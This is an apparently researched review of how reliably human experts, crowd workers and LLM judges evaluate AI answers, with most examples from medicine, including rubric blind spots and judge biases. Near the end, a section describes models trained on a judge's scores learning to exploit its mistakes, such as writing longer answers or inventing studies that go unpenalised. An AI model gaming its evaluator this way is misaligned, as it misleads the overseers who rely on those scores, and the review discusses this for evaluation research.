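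The psychiatrists also disagreed in a consistent direction. The most lenient gave an average score of 4.19 and the strictest 3.64. The lenient one gave the higher score in 52% of their comparisons and the lower score in 15%. If both had applied the same standard and differed only through random error, those percentages would have been similar.

In interviews after the ratings, the psychiatrists described different priorities. The most lenient psychiatrist first asked whether a reply could hurt the user, and generally accepted replies that avoided harm even if they offered little help. The second cared most about whether the user would seek treatment, and worried that a safe but cold reply might make them close the chat and not try again. The strictest looked for attention to the user's culture and circumstances, and wanted the AI to state its limits because it could know so little about either.

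These explanations fit the scores well, but the psychiatrists gave them after finishing the ratings, so they may have made their decisions sound more systematic than they were. With one person for each philosophy, the study also can't show how common these views are among psychiatrists. Jafari and colleagues argue that the strictest psychiatrist was consistent because that person also gave the highest scores for potential harm. But the paper describes the harm scale in two conflicting ways. In one place 5 is the best score on every scale, and in another a higher score means more harm. If the first description is right, the strictest psychiatrist thought the replies less dangerous than the other two did.

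Low agreement in psychiatry predates AI evaluation. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the standard American diagnostic manual, in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. The clinicians in those trials had met the patients, while the raters of AI replies had only a few lines of text and had to imagine who would read them.

### Is it legitimate to average these scores?

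Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging reviewers' ratings is a policy choice, though it looks like neutral arithmetic. A strict standard on the AI's limits may drive away people who have no other support, while a lenient one may let users mistake a chatbot for a therapist. Averaging produces a balance between these harms that nobody has chosen or defended.

They also doubt that more discussion would help. The psychiatrists had already trained together, and longer sessions might have made them conform to one another without improving anyone's judgement. Their dispute over what an AI should disclose did not come from misreading the rubric. One psychiatrist pointed out that no blood test exists for a good response, so there is no correct answer for reviewers to find through discussion.

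Whether the clinic can legitimately average psychiatrists' scores depends on how it will use the result. The average from a large and varied panel fairly describes how favourably psychiatrists view the model overall. But when the clinic is deciding whether to send a particular reply, the average can hide the most important information. Scores of 3 and 3 have the same average as scores of 1 and 5, but the 1 means that one psychiatrist thinks the reply is terrible. When the subject is suicide, that should be enough to hold the reply back until someone has looked at it again.

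For some disputes, the clinic could set a rule, such as requiring every reply about mental health to include a statement that an AI wrote it. Psychiatrists with different views would then nearly always agree on whether a reply included the statement. The rule wouldn't prove the strict psychiatrist right, but patients and regulators could see it and challenge it.

Jafari and colleagues recommend measuring reliability separately for each scale before deciding how to combine scores. Where reliability is low, they suggest asking experts to state their approach in advance and keeping each score linked to the approach behind it. They also treat strong disagreement as a reason for closer human oversight.

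### What does expertise add?

Although experts disagree this much, comparisons with crowd workers suggest that expertise makes a difference, but its value depends on the question. Crowd workers are cheaper reviewers whom researchers recruit online for short tasks.

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared three communication experts with crowd workers on 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and the other offered support. They used 21 questions from four rating schemes, three already published and one that the researchers introduced themselves. The median weighted kappa between experts was 0.58, with individual values from 0.11 to 0.84. Between the crowd and the median expert rating it was 0.33. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20, but its table supports the higher figure.)

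The crowd workers also gave higher average ratings on 18 of the 21 questions. In one set of conversations, the experts judged some responses dismissive, such as a remark that everyone wishes things were different. In 48% of those conversations, at least one crowd worker thought the response validated the other person's feelings or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that neither training nor averaging closes the gap, but their evidence on training is mixed. The crowd workers for one scheme had received an hour of training. Their kappa with the median expert was 0.51 on whether a response explored the other person's experience, well below the 0.74 to 0.84 between pairs of experts. It was 0.70 on whether the response expressed warmth, where pairs of experts reached only 0.35 to 0.56. It was 0.37 on whether the response communicated understanding,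 which was within the range for pairs of experts on that question. The median of three experts' ratings is steadier than one expert's, so the comparison somewhat favours the crowd. Still, an hour of training may be enough for some questions.

The people who had received the support also rated it on nine of the questions. On six of those nine, the crowd's ratings were closer to the recipients' than the experts' were, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suggest that recipients and crowd workers may share a habit of rating generously. Even so, an expert who can recognise textbook empathy may be a poor guide to whether a particular person felt understood, so if the clinic wants to know whether patients find its replies kind, it should ask them.

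The gap was larger for news summaries. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) re-examined human ratings of 1,600 summaries from SummEval, a 2021 collection. Three experts with a background in summarisation research and five crowd workers had scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The table compares how well one expert matched the other two with how well the crowd matched the experts.

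| Quality | One expert against the median of the other two (alpha) | Crowd median against expert median (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Factual consistency with the article | 0.75 | −0.35 |
| Fluency | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Relevance | 0.42 | 0.06 |

Much of the disagreement may come from where each group placed its scores on the scale. The experts' median fluency score was 5 for 86% of summaries, while the crowd's most common score was 4 on every quality. The negative values therefore don't necessarily mean that the crowd preferred the worse summaries. A clearer difference is that the experts' scores for the four qualities varied separately, whereas the crowd's tended to rise and fall together. The crowd workers seem to have based all four scores on one general impression of each summary.

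The crowd workers nevertheless agreed with one another reasonably well. Their alpha was 0.49, compared with 0.41 for the experts in the first round of ratings, so a researcher who looked only at agreement within each group would have chosen the crowd. The experts' alpha rose to 0.71 after a second, corrective round. Such a round can remove real mistakes, but it can also lead people to move towards their colleagues' scores, and the higher alpha doesn't show which happened.

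Expertise can also include local knowledge. In the chest pain case, the original criteria came from a Brazilian conversation, and one required Brazilian emergency numbers. None of the 54 replies met that criterion when it was simply translated into Japanese, but 48 did after physicians adapted it for Japan. A good cardiologist who didn't know the patient's country could also have expected the wrong emergency numbers.

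### Credentials and skill at rating

Someone can know a subject without being good at a particular rating task, and a recruitment form may not establish that they know the subject. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, asked 73 people whether "they" in Reddit comments meant several people, an unspecified person or one specific person. Crowd workers who had declared expertise in the English language were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who had not. Seven local students, chosen for their results in linguistics classes, averaged 80.8%, although nearly all spoke English as a second language.

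Raters who selected the category "English language" on the recruitment site did no better than the others, but this does not show that linguistic knowledge is useless here. Hartmann suspects that the result arose because people may have understood the category to mean much more than linguistics. The students did better than the crowd workers, but there were too few students for the difference to be statistically significant. One student scored 95.7%, higher than any other person or AI model in the study.

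An organisation can measure rating skill directly. The clinic could give each candidate 50 answers with settled labels, including some with dangerous errors, and count how many of the dangerous ones the candidate catches. It should then use different answers to estimate how well the people it hired perform. Hartmann kept the more accurate half of the participants who had passed an attention check, and this group averaged 78.5% accuracy. Hartmann used the same ratings to select the group and to calculate its average, so some of those people may have been lucky, and the group might do less well on new comments.

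Combining verdicts helped much more in this study than it could have helped the psychiatrists. The 41 self-declared experts and seven students averaged about 70% accuracy individually, but their majority vote was right on 86.2% of the comments. Most comments had a correct answer, and people made different mistakes, so the majority outvoted many of the errors.

### What do experts miss?

Even people who know a subject unusually well overlook errors if nothing prompts them to look. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, asked ten scientists to question an AI system about papers they had written. The scientists first judged the answers in their own way, then checked them against a list of error types.

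Without the checklist, all ten scientists noticed that answers were incomplete, and eight noticed that the system had misunderstood a question. Only two noticed that important references were missing, compared with three when using the checklist. The checklist also appeared to help them notice subtle fabrications. Since every scientist used it second, part of the benefit may have come from rereading the answers. The scientists had also written the papers themselves, and someone less familiar with the work would probably miss more.

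Two experts may also miss different things. The physicians in JHealthBench-L reviewed the rubric as well as the replies, and they agreed on 93.7% of its 1,020 criteria, mostly because they rarely objected to anything. Both approved 93.6% of the criteria, which leaves only about one that they agreed was wrong. At least one physician flagged each of the other 64 or so, and their verdicts did not match. Some of these flags concerned wording or structure, on which opinions can differ. Still, a clinic that relies on a single reviewer can infer little from that reviewer's approval about what another expert would find.

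Fluent writing can make errors harder to notice. When one scientist asked what a diffractive optic is, the system explained that it changes light through reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. The answer sounded technical but left out diffraction, the principle the device works by. Another answer, in which the scientist found nothing false, described the properties and uses of these devices when the question was how to make them. The scientists caught both errors, so these examples show how polished text could mislead a reader, but not how often it does.

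Presentation also affects experts' preferences. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 extra instructions to check its work, mostly for layout faults, the share of comparisons it won rose by five percentage points. The instructions also covered correctness, so better appearance may explain only part of the gain. Experts can reasonably prefer a slide deck for its formatting, but formatting shouldn't influence their verdict on whether a medicine is safe. The clinic could reduce this risk by showing reviewers all answers in the same plain format and asking about safety before clarity.

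Fatigue is another likely source of error, although the evidence consists of complaints, not measurements. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise teachers. The teaching experts who helped reported fatigue from repetitive tasks. The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues each gave 2,880 scores but rated each reply only once, so nobody can check whether their standards drifted. A clinic could check for drift by repeating a few answers late in a session, without telling the reviewers, and comparing the two sets of verdicts.

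Reviewers may also use AI themselves. In JHealthBench-L, specialists worked openly from criteria that an LLM had drafted. They accepted the LLM's version for 80.7% of the criteria and rewrote only 4.4% from scratch. Other physicians, who didn't know who had written what, raised problems with 5.0% of the accepted drafts and 6.7% of the specialists' own rewrites. By this measure, the drafts were about as good as the specialists' text. But the specialists had let through five criteria that looked Japanese while containing foreign assumptions. In one type of error, the draft named a Japanese institution that didn't offer the service in question.

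Covert use of AI would be a more serious problem in scoring answers than in writing criteria. If two nurses ask the same chatbot whether an answer is safe, their verdicts may agree because the chatbot gave them the same advice. The clinic would count this as agreement between two people, and might use it as evidence that an LLM judge matches its staff. Asking reviewers to record a verdict before they consult any AI tool would preserve at least one independent judgement.

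### When is disagreement an error?

Scores rarely show why two reviewers disagree, so the clinic has to ask them for their reasons. Suppose a nurse passes an answer about combining two medicines and a doctor fails it. If the nurse overlooked a warning and changes the verdict on seeing it, the disagreement came from an error, and training, a checklist or a second reader could prevent similar errors.

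Reviewers sometimes depart from the expected answer because the instructions are inconsistent. Hartmann's rules classed "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but many participants treated statements about everyone as referring to an unspecified person. Their comments showed they were following another part of the same instructions. These answers counted as wrong, but they led Hartmann to revise the categories. The AI models tended to follow the instructions as written, so their answers were less useful for exposing the inconsistency.

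Vague questions also lower agreement. In the study of empathic communication, experts agreed well on whether someone had given advice or asked about the other person's experience, because they could point to the words. They agreed less on whether a response communicated understanding. The clinic can often improve agreement by asking what a reply contains instead of what it conveys, but the easier question may matter less to the patient.

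Two reviewers probably differ in values if they know the same facts, understand the rubric in the same way and still give different verdicts for reasons they can defend. Each should also reach the same verdict when reviewing the answer again, say a month later, because a verdict caused by tiredness or distraction may change. Without this check, reviewers could excuse careless work as "a difference of professional philosophy".

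Even a dispute about values usually has a factual part. The psychiatrists disagreed about whether a chatbot should remind users that it is not a professional. The clinic could test whether such reminders make patients less likely to mistake the chatbot for a therapist, and whether they make distressed patients leave the conversation. If the reminders do both, someone at the clinic has to decide how many lost conversations are worth one avoided misunderstanding, and be prepared to defend that decision, because further measurement can't settle it.

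## When can an automated scorer replace a human reviewer?

An automated scorer can often replace a human reviewer when someone has specified exactly what a correct output must contain, because the scorer then only has to check for it. It is much less reliable at detecting mistakes that nobody anticipated. The more judgement a task leaves to the scorer, the more evidence an organisation needs before trusting its scores.

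### Exact match and software tests

An exact-match scorer compares an output with a stored answer. It suits multiple-choice questions, appointment dates and calculations with a single result. It costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same text the same score, but a pass shows only that the text matched.

An automated scorer has to find the answer in a model's reply before it can check it, and this step can go badly wrong. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) gave several language models extra medical training and then tested them on MMLU-Pro, a general multiple-choice exam. The scoring program recognised only the wording "the answer is (X)" and marked every other reply wrong. It couldn't read 40.7% of the replies from EuroLLM-22B-Instruct without the medical training. With the training, the unreadable share fell to 2.0% and the model's score rose from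 31.8% to 48.0%. Most of this improvement came from answering in the expected format, but someone who saw only the scores might think the model had gained general knowledge.

A more flexible program reduces this problem. On medical multiple-choice tests, training appeared to improve another model, OLMo-2-32B, by 4.92 percentage points. When the team also accepted answers in other formats, such as a single letter on the last line, the gain shrank to 1.66 points, so about two-thirds of the apparent improvement came from the strict scoring.

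Software tests check what a program does instead of what it looks like. If the clinic asks a model to write a program that calculates a child's dose of paracetamol, tests can confirm that it gives the expected dose for each weight tested. But tests can also pass a faulty program. If the tester got the "expected" doses by running the program itself, the tests would pass however wrong the formula was. If every test used a weight above 10 kg, they would miss an error that affected only infants.

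The clinic can check its tests by putting a deliberate error into a working program, such as a dose ten times too high. If no test fails, the tests are too weak to replace a person who reads the code.

### Computer-checked proofs

A proof covers every case its statement describes, not just the inputs a tester chose. The clinic could ask for a proof that its program never returns more than 15 mg of paracetamol per kilogram of body weight. If the proof checker accepts it, the program cannot exceed that limit for any weight entered.

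But suppose a nurse enters 44 for a child who weighs 44 pounds, or 20 kg. The program treats the number as kilograms and may return up to 660 mg, although the child's limit is 300 mg. The proof is still correct because it concerns only the number the program receives. A proof checker can therefore replace the person who checks each step of the proof, but not the person who checks what the proven statement assumes.

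### How an LLM judge compares two answers

For most patient questions, the clinic has no single correct answer to match and no theorem to prove, so it could use an LLM judge, an approach that began with a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues. Some judges score one answer at a time and must apply the same standard to each. Others compare two answers, which avoids setting a standard.

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues built a judge that compares two answers to a difficult medical case. The clinic could use a similar procedure to compare its current model with a possible replacement. The judge's prompt contains the question, two unnamed answers, and instructions to act as an expert clinician and pick the better answer or call them equal. Another version adds a short rubric and requires a separate preference on clinical soundness, safety, fit with the clinical setting, appropriate confidence, and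 clarity and completeness.

The judge compares each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders. If it picks the same answer both times, that answer wins. If its pick changes with the order, the result is a tie. Three judges built on different models then vote, and the pair counts as a tie if all three disagree. The table shows how this might work for one question about combining ibuprofen with a blood thinner.

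| | Verdict with the current model's answer first | Verdict with the new model's answer first | Combined verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | New model | New model | New model |
| Judge B | New model | Current model | Tie |
| Judge C | New model | New model | New model |
| Majority | | | New model |

Judge B chose the second answer both times, so its verdicts may reflect position more than content.

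A judge can also give different verdicts on the same input, because language models choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Norman and colleagues cite earlier research in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. The clinic could run each order three times and take the majority verdict, which would require 18 verdicts for the pair in the table. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues avoided repeated runs by comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to the three possible verdicts. This method agreed with clinicians about as well as written verdicts did, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.583 against 0.587.

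Those figures come from the 576 pairs on which all the reviewing clinicians agreed. The best judge, Gemma-4-31B, matched the clinicians on 76.4% of them. But unanimous pairs are probably the easiest, and they make up less than half of the 1,325 pairs that at least two clinicians reviewed. On the full set, the judge's kappa with the clinicians' most common verdict was only 0.361. An individual clinician did slightly worse, with a kappa of 0.309 against the other reviewers. The judge could therefore replace an additional clinician, but one clinician's preference is not very informative on these cases.

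The results for safety are less encouraging, because the judge agreed with individual clinicians less than they agreed with one another. Its kappa against individual clinicians' reviews was 0.204, compared with 0.306 between clinicians. The judge's kappa was 0.311 on pairs where the clinicians agreed about safety, but that figure isn't comparable with the 0.306 because it leaves out the disputed pairs.

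A more capable model isn't necessarily a better judge. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the clinicians on 65.5% of the unanimous pairs, slightly less often than any of the smaller open models in the comparison. All the judges ran without extended reasoning, which may have lowered its score.

Showing both orders also didn't make the judge more accurate. Gemma-4-31B matched the clinicians on 78.8% of pairs when it judged each pair once in a random order, and on 76.4% when it judged both orders and a changed verdict counted as a tie. The published counts imply that clinicians called only about 34 of the 576 pairs equal, so most of the extra ties were wrong. Averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders gave 79.0% agreement. It also prevents either answer from benefiting from its position, so it seems preferable when the model provides probabilities.

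### Does a good judge on one test remain good on another?

Norman and colleagues tested 21 LLM judges from nine providers in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgements over 118 runs. They used three benchmarks. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers. JudgeBench has 350 items, including mathematics and coding problems, with labels for objective correctness. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with one preferred and one rejected answer.

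The team measured each judge's agreement with the benchmark's labels. It also tested how verdicts changed when it swapped the order of the answers and, for 17 judges, when it repeated the same comparison three to five times.

The judges' rankings changed considerably between benchmarks. The table gives kappa and rank for six of them.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
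| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1st) | 0.841 (2nd) | 0.898 (1st) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2nd) | 0.875 (1st) | 0.879 (4th) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (3rd) | 0.545 (13th) | 0.826 (12th) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5th) | 0.283 (20th) | 0.769 (17th) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17th) | 0.715 (5th) | 0.834 (10th) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 (18th) | 0.289 (19th) | 0.616 (21st) |

Llama 3.3 70B ranked 15 places lower on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, while MiniMax M2.7 ranked 12 places higher. Some movement is expected because all 21 judges had MT-Bench kappas between 0.376 and 0.511, so small differences could change several ranks. Kappas on JudgeBench varied much more, from 0.271 to 0.875. A judge can apparently match people's preferences between chatbot answers fairly well and still be poor at recognising which answer is correct. A clinic that cares about medical errors should give more weight to a test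 like JudgeBench, and preferably build one from its own questions.

On MT-Bench, raw agreement is higher than kappa partly because only kappa seems to include ties. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 84.9% of the human verdicts when ties were left out. With chance agreement of about one-third, the figure Norman and colleagues use, that would give a kappa of (0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.77. The reported kappa is only 0.511, which corresponds to about 67% agreement. Including ties therefore seems to lower agreement from about 85% to 67%, and correcting for chance lowers the figure from 0.67 to 0.51. Each step accounts for roughly half of the 34-point gap, although Norman and colleagues attribute all of it to chance.

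RewardBench is a useful comparison because it has only two labels and no ties. Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement on it was 95.6%. If chance agreement is one-half, kappa should be about 0.91, close to the reported 0.898, so chance explains almost all of the gap between raw agreement and kappa when there are no ties. The MT-Bench result suggests that judges are much worse at recognising equally good answers than at picking a winner. This matters if the clinic would choose the cheaper of two equally good models.

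### Can a judge be stable and still be biased?

Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge in the study across repeated runs on the same MT-Bench pairs, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.992, but it also had the strongest position bias. Norman and colleagues measure this bias as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons won by the answer in the first position. Each answer appeared equally often in both positions, so a judge without position bias would score zero. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.192, which means it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a similar problem, with an alpha of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125.

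Position bias can be detected only by swapping the order of the answers, and a judge with a low average bias can still change many of its verdicts. MiniMax M2.7 had a position bias of only 0.020, but swapping the order changed its verdict on 18.1% of MT-Bench pairs. Some changes favoured the first position and others the second, so they largely cancelled out in the average. Some of the changes were probably random, since MiniMax M2.7 was also one of the least consistent judges across repeated runs. The clinic should therefore check both the average bias and how often individual verdicts change.

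The problem was usually worse on harder material. Across the 17 judges, changing the order altered an average of 9.9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17.3% on the harder JudgeBench. The rate for GPT-4o-mini rose from 12.7% to 38.0%, but the rate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 3.8% to 2.2%, so strong judges don't necessarily become less stable when questions get harder.

Answer order can also invalidate a test of the judge. The standard program for loading RewardBench puts every preferred answer first, so a judge that always chose the first answer would have 100% raw agreement. Kappa would be zero for every judge, because when one label is always correct, observed agreement equals the agreement expected by chance. Norman and colleagues randomised the order and obtained kappas between 0.616 and 0.898.

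These results describe judges available in spring 2026, and developers have since released stronger models. The team also turned off or limited the models' extended reasoning to make the judges comparable, so their accuracy and biases could differ with full reasoning.

### Judges that answer a narrow question

LLM judges do better when the question is narrow and the evidence is in the text. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) asked 16 models for help with research misconduct, such as fabricating data or hiding contradictory results. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 then classified each response as help or a refusal.

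Three people independently judged a sample of 1,000 responses for refusals. Agreement with their consensus, measured by kappa, was 0.857 for GPT-5.5 and 0.868 for Claude Opus 4.7, compared with 0.852 to 0.894 between pairs of people. Either model could reasonably replace a human reviewer for this task. But recognising a refusal is much easier than deciding whether medical advice is correct, because it is usually clear from the response itself whether it is a refusal.

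A rubric can replace one broad question for a judge with many narrow ones. In HealthBench, which Hisada and colleagues adapted for Japan, a judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a program adds up the points.

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues checked one such judge, Gemma-4-31B, on 29,511 verdicts from HealthBench's test set for graders. Two to five physicians had labelled each item. The researchers used macro F1, which counts both missed cases and false alarms and gives equal weight to "met" and "not met". Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 against the physicians' labels, while physicians scored 0.672 against one another. On this test, the judge was slightly better than a typical physician at predicting what other physicians would decide.

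However, the test covers only 34 general criteria that HealthBench uses across many conversations. It leaves out the criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations, where judges can behave differently. Two judges graded the same gpt-oss-120b answers on all of HealthBench. Gemma-4-31B gave them 59.9%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B gave them 69.3%. On the hardest 1,000 conversations, they gave 34.4% and 50.2%, respectively.

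Compared with scores OpenAI had published using GPT-4.1 as the judge, Gemma-4-31B was more lenient on the conversation-specific criteria and stricter on the general ones, so the clinic couldn't correct for the difference by subtracting a fixed number of points. If the clinic changed its judge between January and February, a nine-point rise might not mean the answers had improved. It would need to grade both months' answers with the same judge.

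### What happens when the rubric doesn't mention the error?

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still give a dangerous answer full marks. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by inserting one medical error into an answer and leaving the rest almost unchanged. The same judge then scored the original and altered answers separately, using the same rubric.

Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample of 117 HealthBench pairs, each containing an original answer and an altered one with an error. Two people reviewed each pair, and in 80.3% of the reviews they judged that the error would change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Yet across 1,921 HealthBench pairs, the two answers received the same score in 57.7% of cases. The original scored higher in 31.1%, and the altered answer scored higher in 11.2%.

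The type of error made a large difference.

| Inserted error | Original scored higher | Tie | Altered answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to wait when the patient needs medical attention | 72.8% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Wrong treatment | 60.5% | 34.0% | 5.6% |
| Wrong dose | 19.9% | 68.5% | 11.6% |
| Wrong numerical threshold, such as a blood pressure target | 15.8% | 71.9% | 12.3% |
| Invented study, statistic or guideline | 18.8% | 65.6% | 15.6% |

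Rubrics often include criteria for when a patient should seek urgent care, so bad advice on this point usually lost marks. But a physician writing a rubric cannot list every study that a model might invent. Adding invented evidence to an answer was hardly more likely to lower its score than to raise it. Some scores may have risen because the judge was inconsistent, or because the added material happened to satisfy another criterion.

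Some of these errors matter less to a patient than others. The clinical reviewers often disagreed about whether invented evidence would change treatment, since a false citation can support correct advice. They agreed strongly about wrong doses and thresholds, but the rubric scores were almost as poor at revealing those errors as they were at revealing invented evidence.

A better judge alone would not solve the problem of ties. Farrow and colleagues graded a second set of altered HealthBench answers with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2, and ties were still the most common result. They were especially common with short rubrics. HealthBench Professional averages about two criteria per question, compared with more than eleven in the HealthBench sample, and 89.2% of its pairs tied.

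More specific criteria can help. In a separate experiment with known correct and incorrect answers, the team used rubrics that listed many medical facts. On the hardest questions, only 3.6% of pairs tied, compared with 39% after the team removed the fact-checking criteria. These rubrics had an unusual advantage, though, because the program that generated them could read the research summaries from which the correct answers came.

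When the team also added criteria for particular types of error, the judge detected 90.6% of invented evidence, 86.4% of unnecessary advice to seek urgent care and 61.8% of wrong treatments. But it often flagged real studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended. The clinic would also have to know in advance which errors to look for.

An automated scorer can check claims against an outside source without a list of possible errors. Farrow and colleagues tested a system that splits an answer into individual claims, searches for evidence on each and labels the claim as supported or unsupported. On 380 pairs that the rubric had scored equally, the system selected the inserted error for checking in 88.7% of cases and labelled it unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors overall.

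It also flagged at least one claim as unsupported in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified that those answers were free of errors, so some of the warnings may have been right. Even so, a similar rate at the clinic would produce warnings on more than 5,000 answers a month. The check could help a reviewer decide where to look, but it couldn't reject answers on its own.

### Agents that open files

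Many outputs are files that a judge can't assess from their text alone. A spreadsheet may show the right total but contain the wrong formula, and a chart may be unreadable. An agent can open these files, look at the pages and run code to inspect their contents.

In *MKA*, Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) used an agent built on GPT-6 Luna to grade work on 200 professional tasks, including engineering reports, financial models and medical documents. Experts wrote an average of 71 criteria for each task, many of which gave the exact value or feature that the file should contain. The agent received the finished files, the original request and the criteria. For each criterion, it had to explain its reasoning before giving a pass or fail, and list the files it had used.

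The instructions show how an automated grader can misread a file. A program that reads a spreadsheet may find an empty cell where a person would see a total, if nobody has opened the file in Excel and saved the calculated result. Another common tool reads the paragraphs of a Word document but skips its tables. The grader must therefore check an image of the page or try another method before it concludes that something is missing.

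Three experts independently graded one output for each of 50 tasks, without knowing which model had produced it. The agent agreed with them on 96.2% of criteria (kappa 0.91), and they agreed with one another on 99.8%. In GDPval, experts agreed on only 71% of their overall preferences, and the automated grader agreed with them on 66%. Much of MKA's high agreement comes from experts having turned each task into specific checks beforehand.

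The agent was wrong on 3.8% of criteria, judged against the experts' majority verdict. It passed 7.1% of the criteria that the experts had failed, and failed 2.1% of those they had passed. It wrongly passed some criteria because the output mentioned the correct value, even though the final answer was different. It wrongly failed some because it required particular wording, or read the code of an interactive page without running it.

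These errors have little effect on an average score. The agent's scores for whole tasks had a 0.966 correlation with the experts' scores. But at a 3.8% error rate, a task with 71 criteria would contain between two and three wrong verdicts. If the clinic required an output to pass every criterion, one wrong verdict could lead it to reject good work. For this reason, Singh and colleagues do not report an all-or-nothing result.

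The agreement figures may also not apply to every criterion, because the human study concentrated on the more important ones and the team removed some repetitive checks that outputs had passed. The agent didn't see the files the model had worked from, so it couldn't have discovered that an expected value in the rubric was wrong. The experts did see those files, and their close agreement with the agent suggests that such mistakes were rare in this sample.

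### Do longer answers win?

An automated judge may favor longer answers even when the extra text adds little. Norman and colleagues found almost no sign of this on MT-Bench. For all 21 judges, the correlation between difference in length and verdict was below 0.011. They caution that the result comes from a single prompt and may not apply to other tasks.

Length mattered more in the medical tests by Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues. Training raised the HealthBench score of one model, Apertus-70B, from 39.4% to 49.3%, but its answers also grew from about 3,250 to 5,060 characters. The team applied an adjustment that subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. This reduced the gain from 10.0 points to 4.6. It also turned a gain of 3.5 points for another model, EuroLLM-22B, into a loss of 3.3.

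A longer answer can deserve a higher score if it includes a warning that the shorter one lacks. Adjusting scores for length removes some of that benefit along with any reward for padding, so it doesn't give the true score. It is still a useful check, because a model that scores higher only before the adjustment may just be writing more. For the clinic, a better test would be whether patients understand and remember the important advice in the longer answer.

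### Do models favour their own answers?

Research has found that LLM judges can recognise and prefer their own text. A judge might also favour models from the same company, or models trained on similar text. If so, a company that used its own model as a judge would make its products look better than they are.

Meguimtsop and colleagues looked for favouritism by comparing their two judges. GPT-5.5 labelled more responses from OpenAI, its developer, as refusals than Claude Opus 4.7 did, by 0.98 percentage points. For responses from Anthropic, which makes Claude, the difference was only 0.10 points. This is weak evidence of favouritism, and the effect would be too small to matter for most decisions. The task also left little room for taste, since the judges only had to decide whether a model had refused.

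The judges differed much more in the medical comparisons. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used three models to judge whether training had improved EuroLLM-9B. Counting a tie as half a win, the trained model won 34.2% of comparisons with Qwen3.8-27B as the judge, 50.5% with Gemma-4-31B and 70.7% with Muse-Glimmer-30B. Depending on the judge, the training appeared to have made the model worse, left it almost unchanged or made it much better.

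Muse-Glimmer-30B uses the same chat format as gpt-oss-120b, the model that wrote the training answers, so it may have favoured a familiar style. But it also rated a version of Gemma-3-27B trained on the same answers less favourably than the other two did, so its similarity to gpt-oss-120b can't explain all the differences.

Using a judge from another company is a sensible precaution. Singh and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, chose an OpenAI model as the judge partly to avoid favouring Google's Gemini. They saw no sign that it favoured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came last of the four models tested. This is only limited evidence, because Astra might have scored even lower with another judge. Grading the same outputs with judges from two or three companies would show whether the ranking depends on the judge.

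### Do several judges correct one another?

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. The three judges used by Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues each picked the clinicians' preferred answer about 85% or 86% of the time, excluding ties. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right 86.2% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge.

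So either the judges made many of the same mistakes, or the clinicians' preferences were sometimes hard to defend. Judges can share mistakes because language models are trained on much of the same text, and often on one another's answers. The model that answers the patient may make the same mistakes too.

The judges in *SciIntBench* also agreed more closely with each other (kappa 0.942) than with the human consensus (about 0.86 for each judge). These figures come from different samples, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they are another reason not to count two LLM judges as two independent reviewers. Checking doses against an outside source, such as a current drug database, is more likely to catch an outdated one than adding a fourth judge.

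### What if the model learns to please the judge?

Developers can use a judge's scores to train a model. The model produces several answers, the judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The model can then learn to exploit any mistake in the judge's scoring. If a rubric gives points for mentioning side effects but doesn't deduct any for inventing a study, training encourages longer answers and does nothing to discourage invented studies.

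Farrow and colleagues cite research in which training on rubric scores made answers more complete but less factually accurate. Training reinforces whatever earns points, so this can happen without any deception by the model. A judge's past agreement with experts may also not last, because experts tested the judge on answers from before the training, and the new model's answers are unusually good at getting high scores from it.

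Something similar can happen without training. If the clinic generated ten replies to every patient and sent the one with the highest score, it would tend to pick both good replies and replies that the judge had overrated. The clinic should check the selected replies against separate criteria or with a different judge. Human reviewers should also read some high-scoring replies, because a clinic that reads only low-scoring ones would miss those the judge overrated.

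### What should an organisation test before it replaces reviewers?

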